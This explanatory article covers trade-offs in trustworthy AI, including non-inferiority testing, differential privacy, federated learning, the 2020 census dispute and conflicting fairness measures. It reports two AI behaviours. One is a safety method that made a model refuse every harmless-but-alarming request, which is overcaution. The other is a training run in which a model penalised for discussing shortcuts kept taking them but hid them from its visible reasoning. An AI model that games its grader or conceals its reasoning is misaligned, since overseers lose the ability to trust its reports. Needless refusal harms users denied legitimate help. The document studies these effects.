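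Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug trials often use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The more familiar test, which looks for evidence of any difference, is wrong for this job because a fix appears safer the less data the team collects. With 1,000 payments in each sample, a fall of 1.5 points is not statistically significant, and a careless team would report "no significant change". With only 100 in each, even a fall from 90% to 82% would not be significant. The non-inferiority test requires the team to show that the fall is tolerable.

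Running both versions on the same payments is usually easier than collecting 3,000 for each. Suppose that of 1,000 fraudulent payments, both versions catch 860, the old one alone catches another 40, and the new one alone catches another 25. The rates are again 90% and 88.5%, but the uncertainty now comes only from the 65 payments on which the versions disagree. The bound falls to about 2.8 points, so the check passes with 1,000 payments instead of 3,000 per version.

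Even this doesn't help with very small groups. If the hospital's old and new models had given identical results on all 40 patients with the blood disorder, the true rate of missed cases could still have risen by as much as 7 percentage points.

The permitted fall needs a justification too. If the bank sees 50,000 fraudulent payments a year, a 3-point fall lets 1,500 more through, and somebody at the bank should be willing to defend that number. The bank still needs the limit as well, because a detector that was barely acceptable before the fix has no room to fall. Small losses add up over several fixes, so the bank should compare each new version with the one it originally approved as well as with the last one.

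Trying many fixes also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. A fix with a true fall of exactly 3 points has a 5% chance of passing. If the team tries ten such fixes and tests each on fresh payments, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. It is safer to pick the best candidate on one set of data and test it once on another.

### What experiments have found

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, checked for side effects across nearly a full table of methods and goals. They trained models to classify the gender of faces in four image sets, applied methods aimed at one goal at a time, and measured the effects on the other goals.

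| Method | Aimed at | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy; robustness varied |
| Fairness-focused training | Fairness | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Explainability and robustness; in less biased models, fairness too |
| Local gradient alignment, which makes explanations of similar images more alike | Explainability | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
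| Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images | Robustness | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

No method improved fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness together, but the amount of harm varied widely. According to Stanford HAI, differential privacy reduced accuracy by up to 33 points in some configurations, while data augmentation had the fewest side effects. The fairness result is the most awkward because the method often failed to improve fairness. It succeeded on a heavily biased model but made a mildly biased one less fair, so a team that relied on the first result could have made its own model worse. The tests covered only image classifiers on a single task, so a hospital could use the table to make predictions but would still need its own tests.

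Language models show similar conflicts. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, surveyed 27 papers on methods that change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Of these papers, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe outputs or attacks, and few examined side effects. They then ran eight methods on four models. One method, SAGE, tells the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering it. On a small open model from the French company Mistral, SAGE raised the refusal rate from 67.5% to 100% for harmful requests, and from 9% to 100% for a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

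The choice of measure could have hidden this. With SAGE, the rated quality of the model's answers on a conversation test rose from 8.2 to 9.1 out of 10, but its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 56% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The success rate fell from 78% to 2% for one kind of attack and rose from 76% to 100% for another. A team that used only one measure in each column could have reported that SAGE improved both usefulness and security, or that it worsened both. Some caution is needed because Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can misclassify answers.

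The researchers also found that side effects on truthfulness and bias were weaker in newer and larger models, but side effects did not disappear. On a Llama model from 2024, a simple safety prompt still cut the knowledge score from 45% to 28%. The method with the fewest side effects on the Mistral model, a small adjustment to how the model picks each word, raised refusals of harmful requests to only about 70%.

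Changes made for reasons other than safety also need to be checked against every characteristic. For example, adapters are small add-on modules that let developers specialise a model with less computation than full retraining. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language technology, adapters kept accuracy close to that of full retraining, but their effect on fairness varied between groups.

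A supplier's upgrade can do more damage. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but 21.7 points lower on privacy. In five of the seven model families compared, the privacy score fell by at least two points from one generation to the next. It rose slightly for xAI's Grok, so the loss is not inevitable. Because the models differ in many ways, the scores can't establish which change was responsible. A buyer can still repeat its privacy tests before accepting an upgrade.

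A side effect is most worrying when it also makes the measurement unreliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains an example. AI models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly, and developers can often spot this because the shortcut is discussed in the model's written reasoning. Google examined a small training run in which the grader could see this reasoning, so discussion of shortcuts could lower the grade. Such discussion fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

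A team that measured only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. This was one small run and not part of any released model, but it is still a strong reason to include at least one measure that the response can't influence directly, such as an inspection of the finished work.

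### Joining the results in an assurance case

A full table may contain dozens of results, and they don't add up to a decision by themselves. An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each of these to evidence. Engineers have long used such arguments for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Suppose the hospital wants to use the noisy model for most patients and the checklist for those with the blood disorder. Its main claim is that this arrangement is acceptable, and the supporting claims might be:

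- The model misses few enough cases among other patients. Evidence: it missed 48 of 960, or 5%.
- An attacker can't identify training records. Evidence: a tester identified none of 1,000.
- Nurses can cope with more false alarms. Evidence: a two-week trial on one ward.
- Patients with the blood disorder get the checklist. Evidence: the record system flags their diagnosis.

Writing the argument out exposes gaps that the table does not. The last claim depends on the diagnosis being in the record, but some patients will have the disorder undiagnosed. They would get the noisy model, and the test results don't cover them. The second claim assumes that a real attacker is no more skilled than the tester. The hospital can look for evidence on these points or state them as assumptions.

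An assurance case can also make a weak conclusion look solid. If the main claim needs five independent supporting claims, and the hospital is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. Readers seldom do that multiplication. The format also encourages people to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work on the case had left many hazards unresolved.

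One remedy is to have someone outside the project challenge the argument, and to print each objection next to the claim it concerns. The hospital should also report its failed and inconclusive results. A reader who sees "8 of 40, limit not shown" will understand why patients with the blood disorder need the checklist, and will know what to ask if someone later proposes dropping it.

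## When privacy protection costs accuracy

In the hospital's test, the noisy model missed twice as many sepsis cases as the old model among patients with the blood disorder. Chance may account for part of the increase, but the mathematics of privacy protection also implies that accuracy will fall and that small groups will bear most of the loss.

### How a model gives away its training data

During training, a model comes to fit its training records partly by learning general patterns and partly by memorising individual records. General patterns work well for a typical patient, because thousands of similar records support the same prediction, but not for a patient with a rare disorder and odd blood results. The model may fit that patient's record only by memorising it, so unusual people are often the ones it is most likely to expose.

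Models are usually more confident about records they were trained on. Someone who already has a patient's record can run it through the model and use the model's confidence to judge whether that patient was in the training data. If all the data came from a cancer ward, a patient's presence in it reveals a diagnosis. Language models can also reproduce training text word for word. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document and checking whether they continued with the next 50. Every ordinary version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, had memorised a detectable amount of text.

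A system can also invade privacy without memorising anyone's data. Smart electricity meters, for example, record power use in enough detail to show when people are active at home. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes this example from version 1.1 of NIST's Privacy Framework, released on 8 December (NIST, 2026). The framework's new section on AI covers models that infer sensitive details about people and models whose developers collected training data without consent.

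### The available responses

| Response | How it protects people | What it leaves exposed | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect less | The organisation never holds the data | Whatever it still collects | Lost signals; without group labels, nobody can test for bias |
| Remove identifiers | Names, addresses and patient numbers disappear | People whose other details are unusual | Small, unless dates and places go too |
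| Differential privacy | Noise hides the effect of any one record | Facts about groups | Accuracy, mostly for small groups |
| Federated learning | Sites train a shared model without pooling records | The updates that sites send, and the finished model | Accuracy, if the sites differ a lot |
| Encrypted computation | Computers work on data they cannot read | The finished model | Computing time |
| Synthetic data | Users get artificial records that resemble the real ones | Real records that the generator has memorised | Rare cases may vanish |

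Collecting less personal data is the natural place to start, because it can sometimes be done without losing accuracy. If the sepsis model does equally well without home addresses, the hospital can drop them. Under the voluntary Privacy Framework, teams decide how much personal data a model needs and compare their current practices with the protections they want. The gaps become a list of changes to make. Pogorelec gives the example of a retailer that maps which vendors receive customer data and finds that some get more than they need.

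Removing identifiers protects people less than it seems to. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, date of birth and sex together are enough to single out 87% of Americans, and a hospital record contains far more information than that.

Some of these methods work best in combination. Encryption hides records during training, but the finished model can still reveal what it has memorised. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but somebody usually handles the raw records before noise is added. A synthetic dataset is only as private as the generator that produced it, so a careful team trains the generator with differential privacy.

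### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a computation that involves chance, such as training with random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0, the factor is 1, and the output is completely private but useless because it doesn't depend on anyone's data.

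The factor also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a certain patient's record is in the data. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the output can raise that probability to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Epsilon | Largest change in probability | Attacker's certainty rises from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
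| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 99.97% |
| 20 | about 485 million times | almost 100% |

These limits hold even for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset.

Differential privacy guarantees only that one person's taking part in a study makes little difference to the results. It doesn't stop anyone from learning about groups. If a study finds that smokers get more lung cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part.

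Private training usually relies on a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. Delta has to be tiny because, if it were one in a thousand, a program could publish each record in full with a probability of one in a thousand and still meet the definition. With the hospital's 40,000 records, the program would expose about 40 patients.

### Why small groups lose most

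Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients had sepsis last year. One patient can change that count by at most 1. To hide that change, the hospital adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The density peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, and b sets its width.

Adding one patient shifts the curve by 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b = 1/ε makes this maximum e^ε, as the definition requires. When ε is 0.5, b is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

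An error of 2.8 is 0.3% of a count of 1,000 but 28% of a count of 10, and about one time in 12 the noise will move the count by 5 or more. Hiding one person takes the same amount of noise in a group of any size. For a group of n people the typical relative error is √2/(εn), so a group a hundred times smaller has a relative error a hundred times larger. To publish the count of 10 with an error of only 0.3%, the hospital would need an epsilon of 50, which would allow one person's record to change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^50, a 22-digit number.

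Counts also vary by chance from year to year. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, so nobody would notice the noise added for privacy. A count that averages 10 typically varies by about 3.2, and the added noise is nearly as large as that variation. A doctor who wants to know whether sepsis is becoming more common among patients with the blood disorder would have to wait much longer for an answer.

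Epsilons add up when several results use the same people's data. Twenty statistics about the same patients, each with an epsilon of 0.5, can have a total epsilon of 10. For counts of groups that don't overlap, the total stays at 0.5 because each patient affects only one count.

### Training a model privately

A model has millions of parameters instead of a single count, but the method is similar. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of records and works out a gradient for each one, meaning the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the error on that record. It then averages the gradients and moves the model a small step. The usual private version changes this procedure as follows:

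1. Draw a batch of records at random.
2. Clip each record's gradient. If it is longer than a set limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size to get an average, and update the model.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

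Clipping ensures that no record can move the model by more than a known amount, just as no patient can change a count by more than 1. Simply adding up the privacy loss from thousands of steps would greatly overstate the total. Software called a privacy accountant calculates a tighter total, partly because it takes into account that an attacker doesn't know which records were in which batch.

Clipping and noise both affect small groups more. A model predicts unusual patients badly, so their gradients tend to be long and clipping shortens them more. A limit of 1 cuts a gradient of length 5 by 80% but leaves one of length 0.8 unchanged. The noise then hides much of what remains. Suppose the hospital trains on batches of 400 records, with a C of 1 and a σ of 3. On average, three records in a batch belong to patients with the blood disorder, and their clipped gradients add up to at most 3 in any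 direction. The noise in that direction also has a standard deviation of 3, which is less than 1% of the largest possible total for the other 397 patients. Training for longer would average out some of the noise, but every extra step adds to epsilon.

Very large batches reduce the effect of the noise because training adds it once per batch and then divides it by the batch size. To train VaultGemma, Google's privately trained language model, Sinha and colleagues used batches of about 518,000 pieces of text at each of 100,000 steps. With a batch of 512, the same noise would have been about a thousand times larger after averaging. A hospital with 40,000 records doesn't have enough data for batches as large as Google's.

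### Training across hospitals

Federated learning is one way to train a model on more data. A server sends the current model to several hospitals, each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back the changes, and the server combines them. The records never leave the hospitals, but the changes can still reveal information from them, so hospitals need further protection. They can add noise to their changes before sending them, or trust the server to add it afterwards. Adding noise before sending protects patients even from the server, but it reduces accuracy more. If 50 hospitals each add the same amount of noise, the sum of their changes contains about seven times as much noise as if the server had added that amount once.

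Hospitals can use encryption instead. Homomorphic encryption lets the server combine changes it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation splits each change into pieces that mean nothing separately.

Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, compared noise with both kinds of encryption. They used two sets of 70,000 small images (handwritten digits and items of clothing), 4,320 brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They divided each dataset among 50 simulated sites, five of which took part in each of 20 rounds, and ran every experiment ten times. The sites had similar data in some experiments and different data in others, where some hospitals had 80% Alzheimer's scans and others 80% healthy ones. They measured unfairness mainly by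 how much the model's error varied between sites.

When sites differed strongly, noise increased this variation by up to 20%. Homomorphic encryption kept the fairness measures within 5% of the baseline but took two to three times as much computing. With the brain scans, the server added so much noise that training broke down and the researchers couldn't calculate the variation. Each simulated hospital had only about 86 scans, so a network of real hospitals with thousands of scans each should do better. The researchers concluded that, in fraud detection, noise hurt smaller institutions most. They recommend encryption for health care and finance.

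Fairness is a weaker reason to use encryption than that recommendation suggests. Wasif and colleagues write that a larger epsilon, which means less noise, makes results more equal between sites. Their results for clothing images support this when the sites have similar data, but their results for handwritten digits do not. As epsilon rose from 2 to 8, the variation between sites with similar digits roughly doubled, from 0.0066 to 0.0126, and the variation between sites with different digits rose fivefold. This may be because a very noisy model performs badly everywhere, which makes the sites look equal. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore report the accuracy at the worst site as well as the variation between sites.

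Encryption also left the finished model easier to attack than adding noise did. In one comparison on brain scans from dissimilar hospitals, the score for identifying training records was 0.94 with homomorphic encryption and 0.71 with noise added at each hospital. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper's formula cannot give a result above 0.5. Encryption is still expected to score higher in theory, because it produces the same model as ordinary training, including everything the model has memorised. A hospital that chose encryption for fairness would still need to run its identification test on the finished model.

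### What private language models lose

VaultGemma has a billion parameters and an epsilon of at most 2. At its release in 2025 it was the largest open language model that anyone had trained privately from the start. Sinha and colleagues ran the same memorisation test on it as on the ordinary Gemma models, using about a million samples of training text, and detected no memorised text. Its scores on other tests show the price:

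| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, similar size, no privacy | GPT-2, from 2019, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |

VaultGemma scored only three points lower than Gemma 3 on social situations, but its trivia score was almost three-quarters lower. Thousands of texts illustrate how people behave, while an obscure fact may appear in only a few. Private training makes it hard for a model to learn such a fact, much as it does with details about a patient with a rare disorder. Gemma 3 also had newer training data and methods, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

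The noise can cause a model to write false statements as well as leaving gaps in its knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and measured the share of claims that the corresponding Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, the private model, and 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles. Where VaultGemma lacked knowledge, it wrote false statements instead of writing less.

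According to the researchers, noise leads to false statements by flattening the model's predictions. A model picks each word from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and private training spreads the probability over more of them, including wrong ones. A deliberately simple model that learned only which word follows which showed the same pattern, making more false statements as the noise increased.

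Ramesh and colleagues also invented facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them, repeating some facts more often than others. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none, not even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used a small, old model and only five facts at each frequency, so the threshold will be different elsewhere, but few facts in a hospital's notes appear hundreds of times.

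Developers often judge privately trained models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of real text, but this test could miss an increase in false claims. In these experiments, privately trained models often had better perplexity than the ordinary model but made more false claims. A hospital that wants to use a privately trained model to draft discharge summaries should therefore check the facts in the summaries.

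### The dispute over the US census

The US Census Bureau must publish detailed statistics and, by law, keep everyone's answers confidential. In an internal experiment, it used published tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct individual records, then matched them to commercial data and correctly identified about 52 million people, 17% of the population. For the 2020 census, it therefore used differential privacy to add noise to almost all population counts below state level. It added no noise to state totals, which determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives.

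The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper questioned the need for the noise, arguing that random guessing would have reproduced many of the reconstructed records. Local officials and researchers objected that the noise distorted figures for small places. This is expected, because the same amount of noise is a larger share of a small count. Replacing impossible negative counts with zero added more distortion by making very small groups look larger on average.

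On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned noise from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes accuracy a primary objective. The preferred alternative to noise is "coarsening", which means rounding figures or grouping them into ranges, and the bureaus may withhold figures as a last resort.

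Neither publishing a range nor withholding the figure solves the problem of small groups. If the true count is 10, adding noise with an epsilon of 0.5 will usually give a figure between 7 and 13. A range might be as wide as "0 to 19", and withholding the figure gives the reader no information. Ranges can also reveal the exact count. If one table lists a group as "0 to 10" and another lists it as "10 to 19", the count must be 10. However, a range does show how precise it is, while a noisy count looks exact unless the publisher states the error.

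Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues that banning a tool does not remove the underlying trade-off. The first effects support this. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a critical guide from the Association of Public Data Users, reports that the one-year results of the American Community Survey were delayed indefinitely as of August. Even some critics of the 2020 method worry about the order. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that census officials have conceded the order will make some data impossible to publish. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that figures on race and ethnicity may be lost. The bureau has not yet decided what it will publish from the 2030 census.

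### How to choose epsilon

The accuracy an organisation needs sets a minimum for epsilon, and the privacy it owes people sets a maximum. Suppose the hospital publishes the yearly number of sepsis cases among patients with the blood disorder, about 20, and wants the noise to have a standard deviation of no more than 2. That requires an epsilon of at least √2/2, or 0.71. The privacy officer decides that no release may raise an attacker's certainty from 50% to more than 75%, so e^ε can be at most 3 and epsilon at most 1.1. Any value between 0.71 and 1.1 meets both requirements.

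Suppose the hospital wants three such tables about the same patients, by age, sex and ward. Each needs an epsilon of 0.71, so the total is 2.1, which is above the maximum. The hospital has to drop tables, accept more error or persuade the privacy officer to raise the maximum. If it hadn't done this calculation, it might have published all three without noticing the conflict.

No formula gives a trained model's accuracy at a given epsilon, so the team has to train versions with different values of epsilon and test each on every group that matters. Trial runs on real records also use up some of the privacy budget, so it is better to tune mostly on public data.

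NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is mainly intended to help organisations assess claims about differential privacy. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy limits that risk but does not eliminate it. The guidelines don't prescribe a single epsilon for every use. They also cover the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as "one record", and who can see the data before noise is added.

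The unit a privacy guarantee covers can matter more than its epsilon. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count as separate units. If a person's details appear in seven sequences, the epsilon for that person can be as high as 14. A hospital should ask for a guarantee per patient, because one patient may have dozens of records.

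The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection distinguishes "statistical accuracy", how often a system gives the right answer, from the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. A system doesn't have to be right every time to be lawful. The guidance recognises that more data can make a system more accurate but also increases the risk to the people in the data. It tells organisations to identify such trade-offs when they design or buy a system, look for technical ways to reduce them, make someone accountable for the final decision, and review it regularly. Organisations must set the numbers themselves, so the hospital would still need to calculate its own minimum and maximum.

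### What softens the conflict

More data helps most. With ten times as many patients, the same noise causes a tenth of the relative error. The hospital would need more patients with the blood disorder in particular, since another 40,000 ordinary records would do little to improve accuracy for them. Joining with nine similar hospitals could raise the number of these patients from 300 to 3,000, but it would also expose ten times as many people to whatever risk remains.

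Another option is to train a model on public data first and use private training only for the sensitive part, so the model has less to learn from the noisy steps. When Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from 2021, it kept its existing knowledge but learned little that was new. On recent AI topics, which the fine-tuning articles covered, 37.7% of its claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8, and 32.9% with no fine-tuning. Public pre-training therefore suits a task that mostly needs general knowledge, but it is a poor fit when the model has to learn rare facts from private notes.

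Protecting privacy only in a later stage of training also leaves the earlier data unprotected. Sinha and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised personal details from the web before that stage, so calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security.

An organisation can also protect only the sensitive fields. If a hospital considers HIV status sensitive but not blood pressure, it can add noise only to HIV status, which preserves more accuracy than adding noise to both. This works only if nobody can infer the sensitive field from the others. A list of prescriptions, for example, would reveal HIV status almost as well as the diagnosis itself.

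### Signs of a bad resolution

A very large epsilon is the clearest warning that a privacy guarantee is weak. At an epsilon of 20, the guarantee allows an attacker who starts with even odds to become nearly certain. The system may still resist every attack that testers try, but the organisation should then say that its evidence for privacy comes from those tests. A large total can be more reasonable if it covers many separate releases. The Census Bureau's epsilon for its 2020 redistricting data was 19.61, but this was spread over a huge number of tables, so any one table had much stronger protection than an epsilon of 19.61 would guarantee.

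A small epsilon can mislead if it covers only part of how the data is used. If a hospital retrains its model every month on the same patients with an epsilon of 2, the total after a year can be as high as 24. Judging a vendor's claim of "epsilon 2" therefore also requires knowing the privacy unit, the delta and the number of releases.

A method may also improve accuracy without anyone having worked out how much privacy it guarantees. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), a dissertation on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, reports that adjusting the noise during training gave better accuracy than fixed noise. It acknowledges that it neither fully establishes how much privacy remained nor tests the model against attacks. Until someone does both, the improvement could result from weaker protection.

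Finally, an organisation can protect privacy so strongly that the system no longer works for some of the people it serves, and still use it for them. The model couldn't learn the blood disorder at any epsilon the privacy officer would accept, so the hospital would make this mistake if it dropped the nurse's checklist for patients with the disorder.

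## When fairness conflicts with accuracy, with privacy or with itself

The noise that protected the hospital's records seemed to raise missed cases mostly among patients with the blood disorder, so a privacy fix may have created a fairness problem. Several repairs are possible, but each can make another measure worse. Sometimes that measure is also one of fairness, and then part of the conflict comes from arithmetic. Better engineering can reduce that part but seldom remove it.

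### Four ways to make a model fairer

Meding sorts fairness methods by whether they act before, during or after training. A team can also reconsider what the model predicts.

| Response | What the team does | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the data | Counts some training records more than others | Predicted risks may stop matching real frequencies; other groups may lose |
| Constrain the training | Penalises the model for gaps between groups | Lower overall accuracy; the better-served group may simply get worse |
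| Set separate thresholds | Flags each group at a different predicted risk | People with the same risk get different treatment; staff must know each person's group |
| Change what is predicted | Replaces the outcome the model learns | New data to collect; old accuracy figures no longer compare |

Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 old case files, 500 from each of two groups, and its investigators found errors in 200 files from group A and 300 from group B. If errors were unrelated to group, we would expect 250 in each. A common reweighting method, from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012), divides the expected number by the actual one. Each group A file with errors counts 250/200 = 1.25 times, and each group B file with errors counts 250/300 = 0.83 times. For files without errors, the weights are swapped. The model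 then trains as if half the people in each group had made errors. If the investigators had been harsher on group B, this corrects the data. If the difference was real, the model will underestimate the risk in group B and overestimate it in group A.

A constraint changes the goal of training. Instead of minimising error alone, the computer minimises

error + λ × gap,

where the gap might be the difference in missed cases between two groups, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily it counts. Nothing in this formula controls how the gap closes. A model that misses 5% of cases in one group and 20% in another can reach a gap of zero by missing 20% in both, which helps nobody. A limit on the gap therefore needs a limit on each group's own rate beside it.

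Using separate thresholds doesn't require retraining the model, so the privacy results would still hold. The hospital might alert doctors at a predicted risk of 20% for most patients, but at 10% for those with the blood disorder. However, if the noise has left the model unable to tell sick patients in that group from healthy ones, lowering the threshold reduces missed cases only by adding false alarms.

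Doctors routinely treat patients differently according to diagnosis, but employers can't treat people differently according to race or sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Meding explains that in EU law, treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute can be direct discrimination even if nobody intended it. A neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

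Changing what the model predicts can achieve more than any of these adjustments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, which was using costs as a proxy for illness.

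### Why fairness measures conflict with one another

People who want a fair model usually want three things to be equal across groups: the share of flags that are correct, the share of missed cases and the share of false alarms. If the groups differ in base rate (the share of people who are true cases), all three can't be equal unless the model is perfect or useless.

Suppose the model assesses 1,000 people from group A, where the base rate is 40%, and 1,000 from group B, where it is 20%. In both groups, it misses 30% of cases and 80% of its flags are correct.

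| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 400 | 200 |
| Cases caught (70%) | 280 | 140 |
| Total flags, of which 80% are correct | 350 | 175 |
| Wrong flags | 70 | 35 |
| People who are not cases | 600 | 800 |
| False alarms | 70/600 = 11.7% | 35/800 = 4.4% |

A person in group A who has done nothing wrong is almost three times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova put the relationship into a formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If p is the base rate, v the share of flags that are correct and m the share of cases missed, then

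false alarms = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Because v and m are the same in both groups, the false alarm rate depends only on the base rate p, so it must differ when the base rates differ. The formula gives 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 11.7% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 4.4% for group B.

The team can choose which measure differs between the groups. If it lowers group A's false alarm rate to 4.4% while keeping 80% of flags correct, the model would miss 74% of group A's cases. If it instead raises group B's false alarm rate to 11.7% and keeps the share of missed cases at 30% in both groups, only 60% of group B's flags would be correct.

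Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, true cases have the same average score in both groups, and non-cases have the same average score in both groups. Scores can meet all three only if they predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

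This explains a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

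Better prediction reduces the conflict. If 95% of flags were correct and the model missed only 5% of cases, the false alarm rates for the two groups in the example would be 3.3% and 1.3%. The base rates may also be misleading. Police records count arrests rather than crimes, so two groups that behave alike can have different recorded rates if police watch one more closely.

### Which measure suits which use

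The choice depends mainly on how a flag affects the person flagged. A sepsis alert brings help, so the patients the model misses are harmed most, and the hospital should prioritize equal rates of missed cases across groups. A fraud flag brings an investigation. Being wrongly flagged is the worst outcome for an applicant, so the natural goal is equal false alarm rates.

If doctors act on the predicted risk itself, calibration within each group should come first, so that a given figure means the same risk whichever group a patient belongs to. Equal selection rates make most sense if nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, or if the system distributes something that should reach every group equally, such as an advertisement for a public training scheme.

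These are starting points, and the same data can support opposite choices. If a city used its welfare records to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied, a flag would lead to an offer of money, so missed cases would matter more than false alarms.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

In theory, a fairness rule can't improve the best achievable accuracy and will often lower it. The most accurate policy flags everyone above a single level of risk, and a rule that requires anything else replaces some higher-risk people with lower-risk ones. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimated the effect for defendants in Broward County. Compared with detaining the same number of people purely by risk, requiring equal false alarm rates across groups would have raised violent crime by released defendants by about 7%,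 and requiring equal detention rates would have raised it by about 9%.

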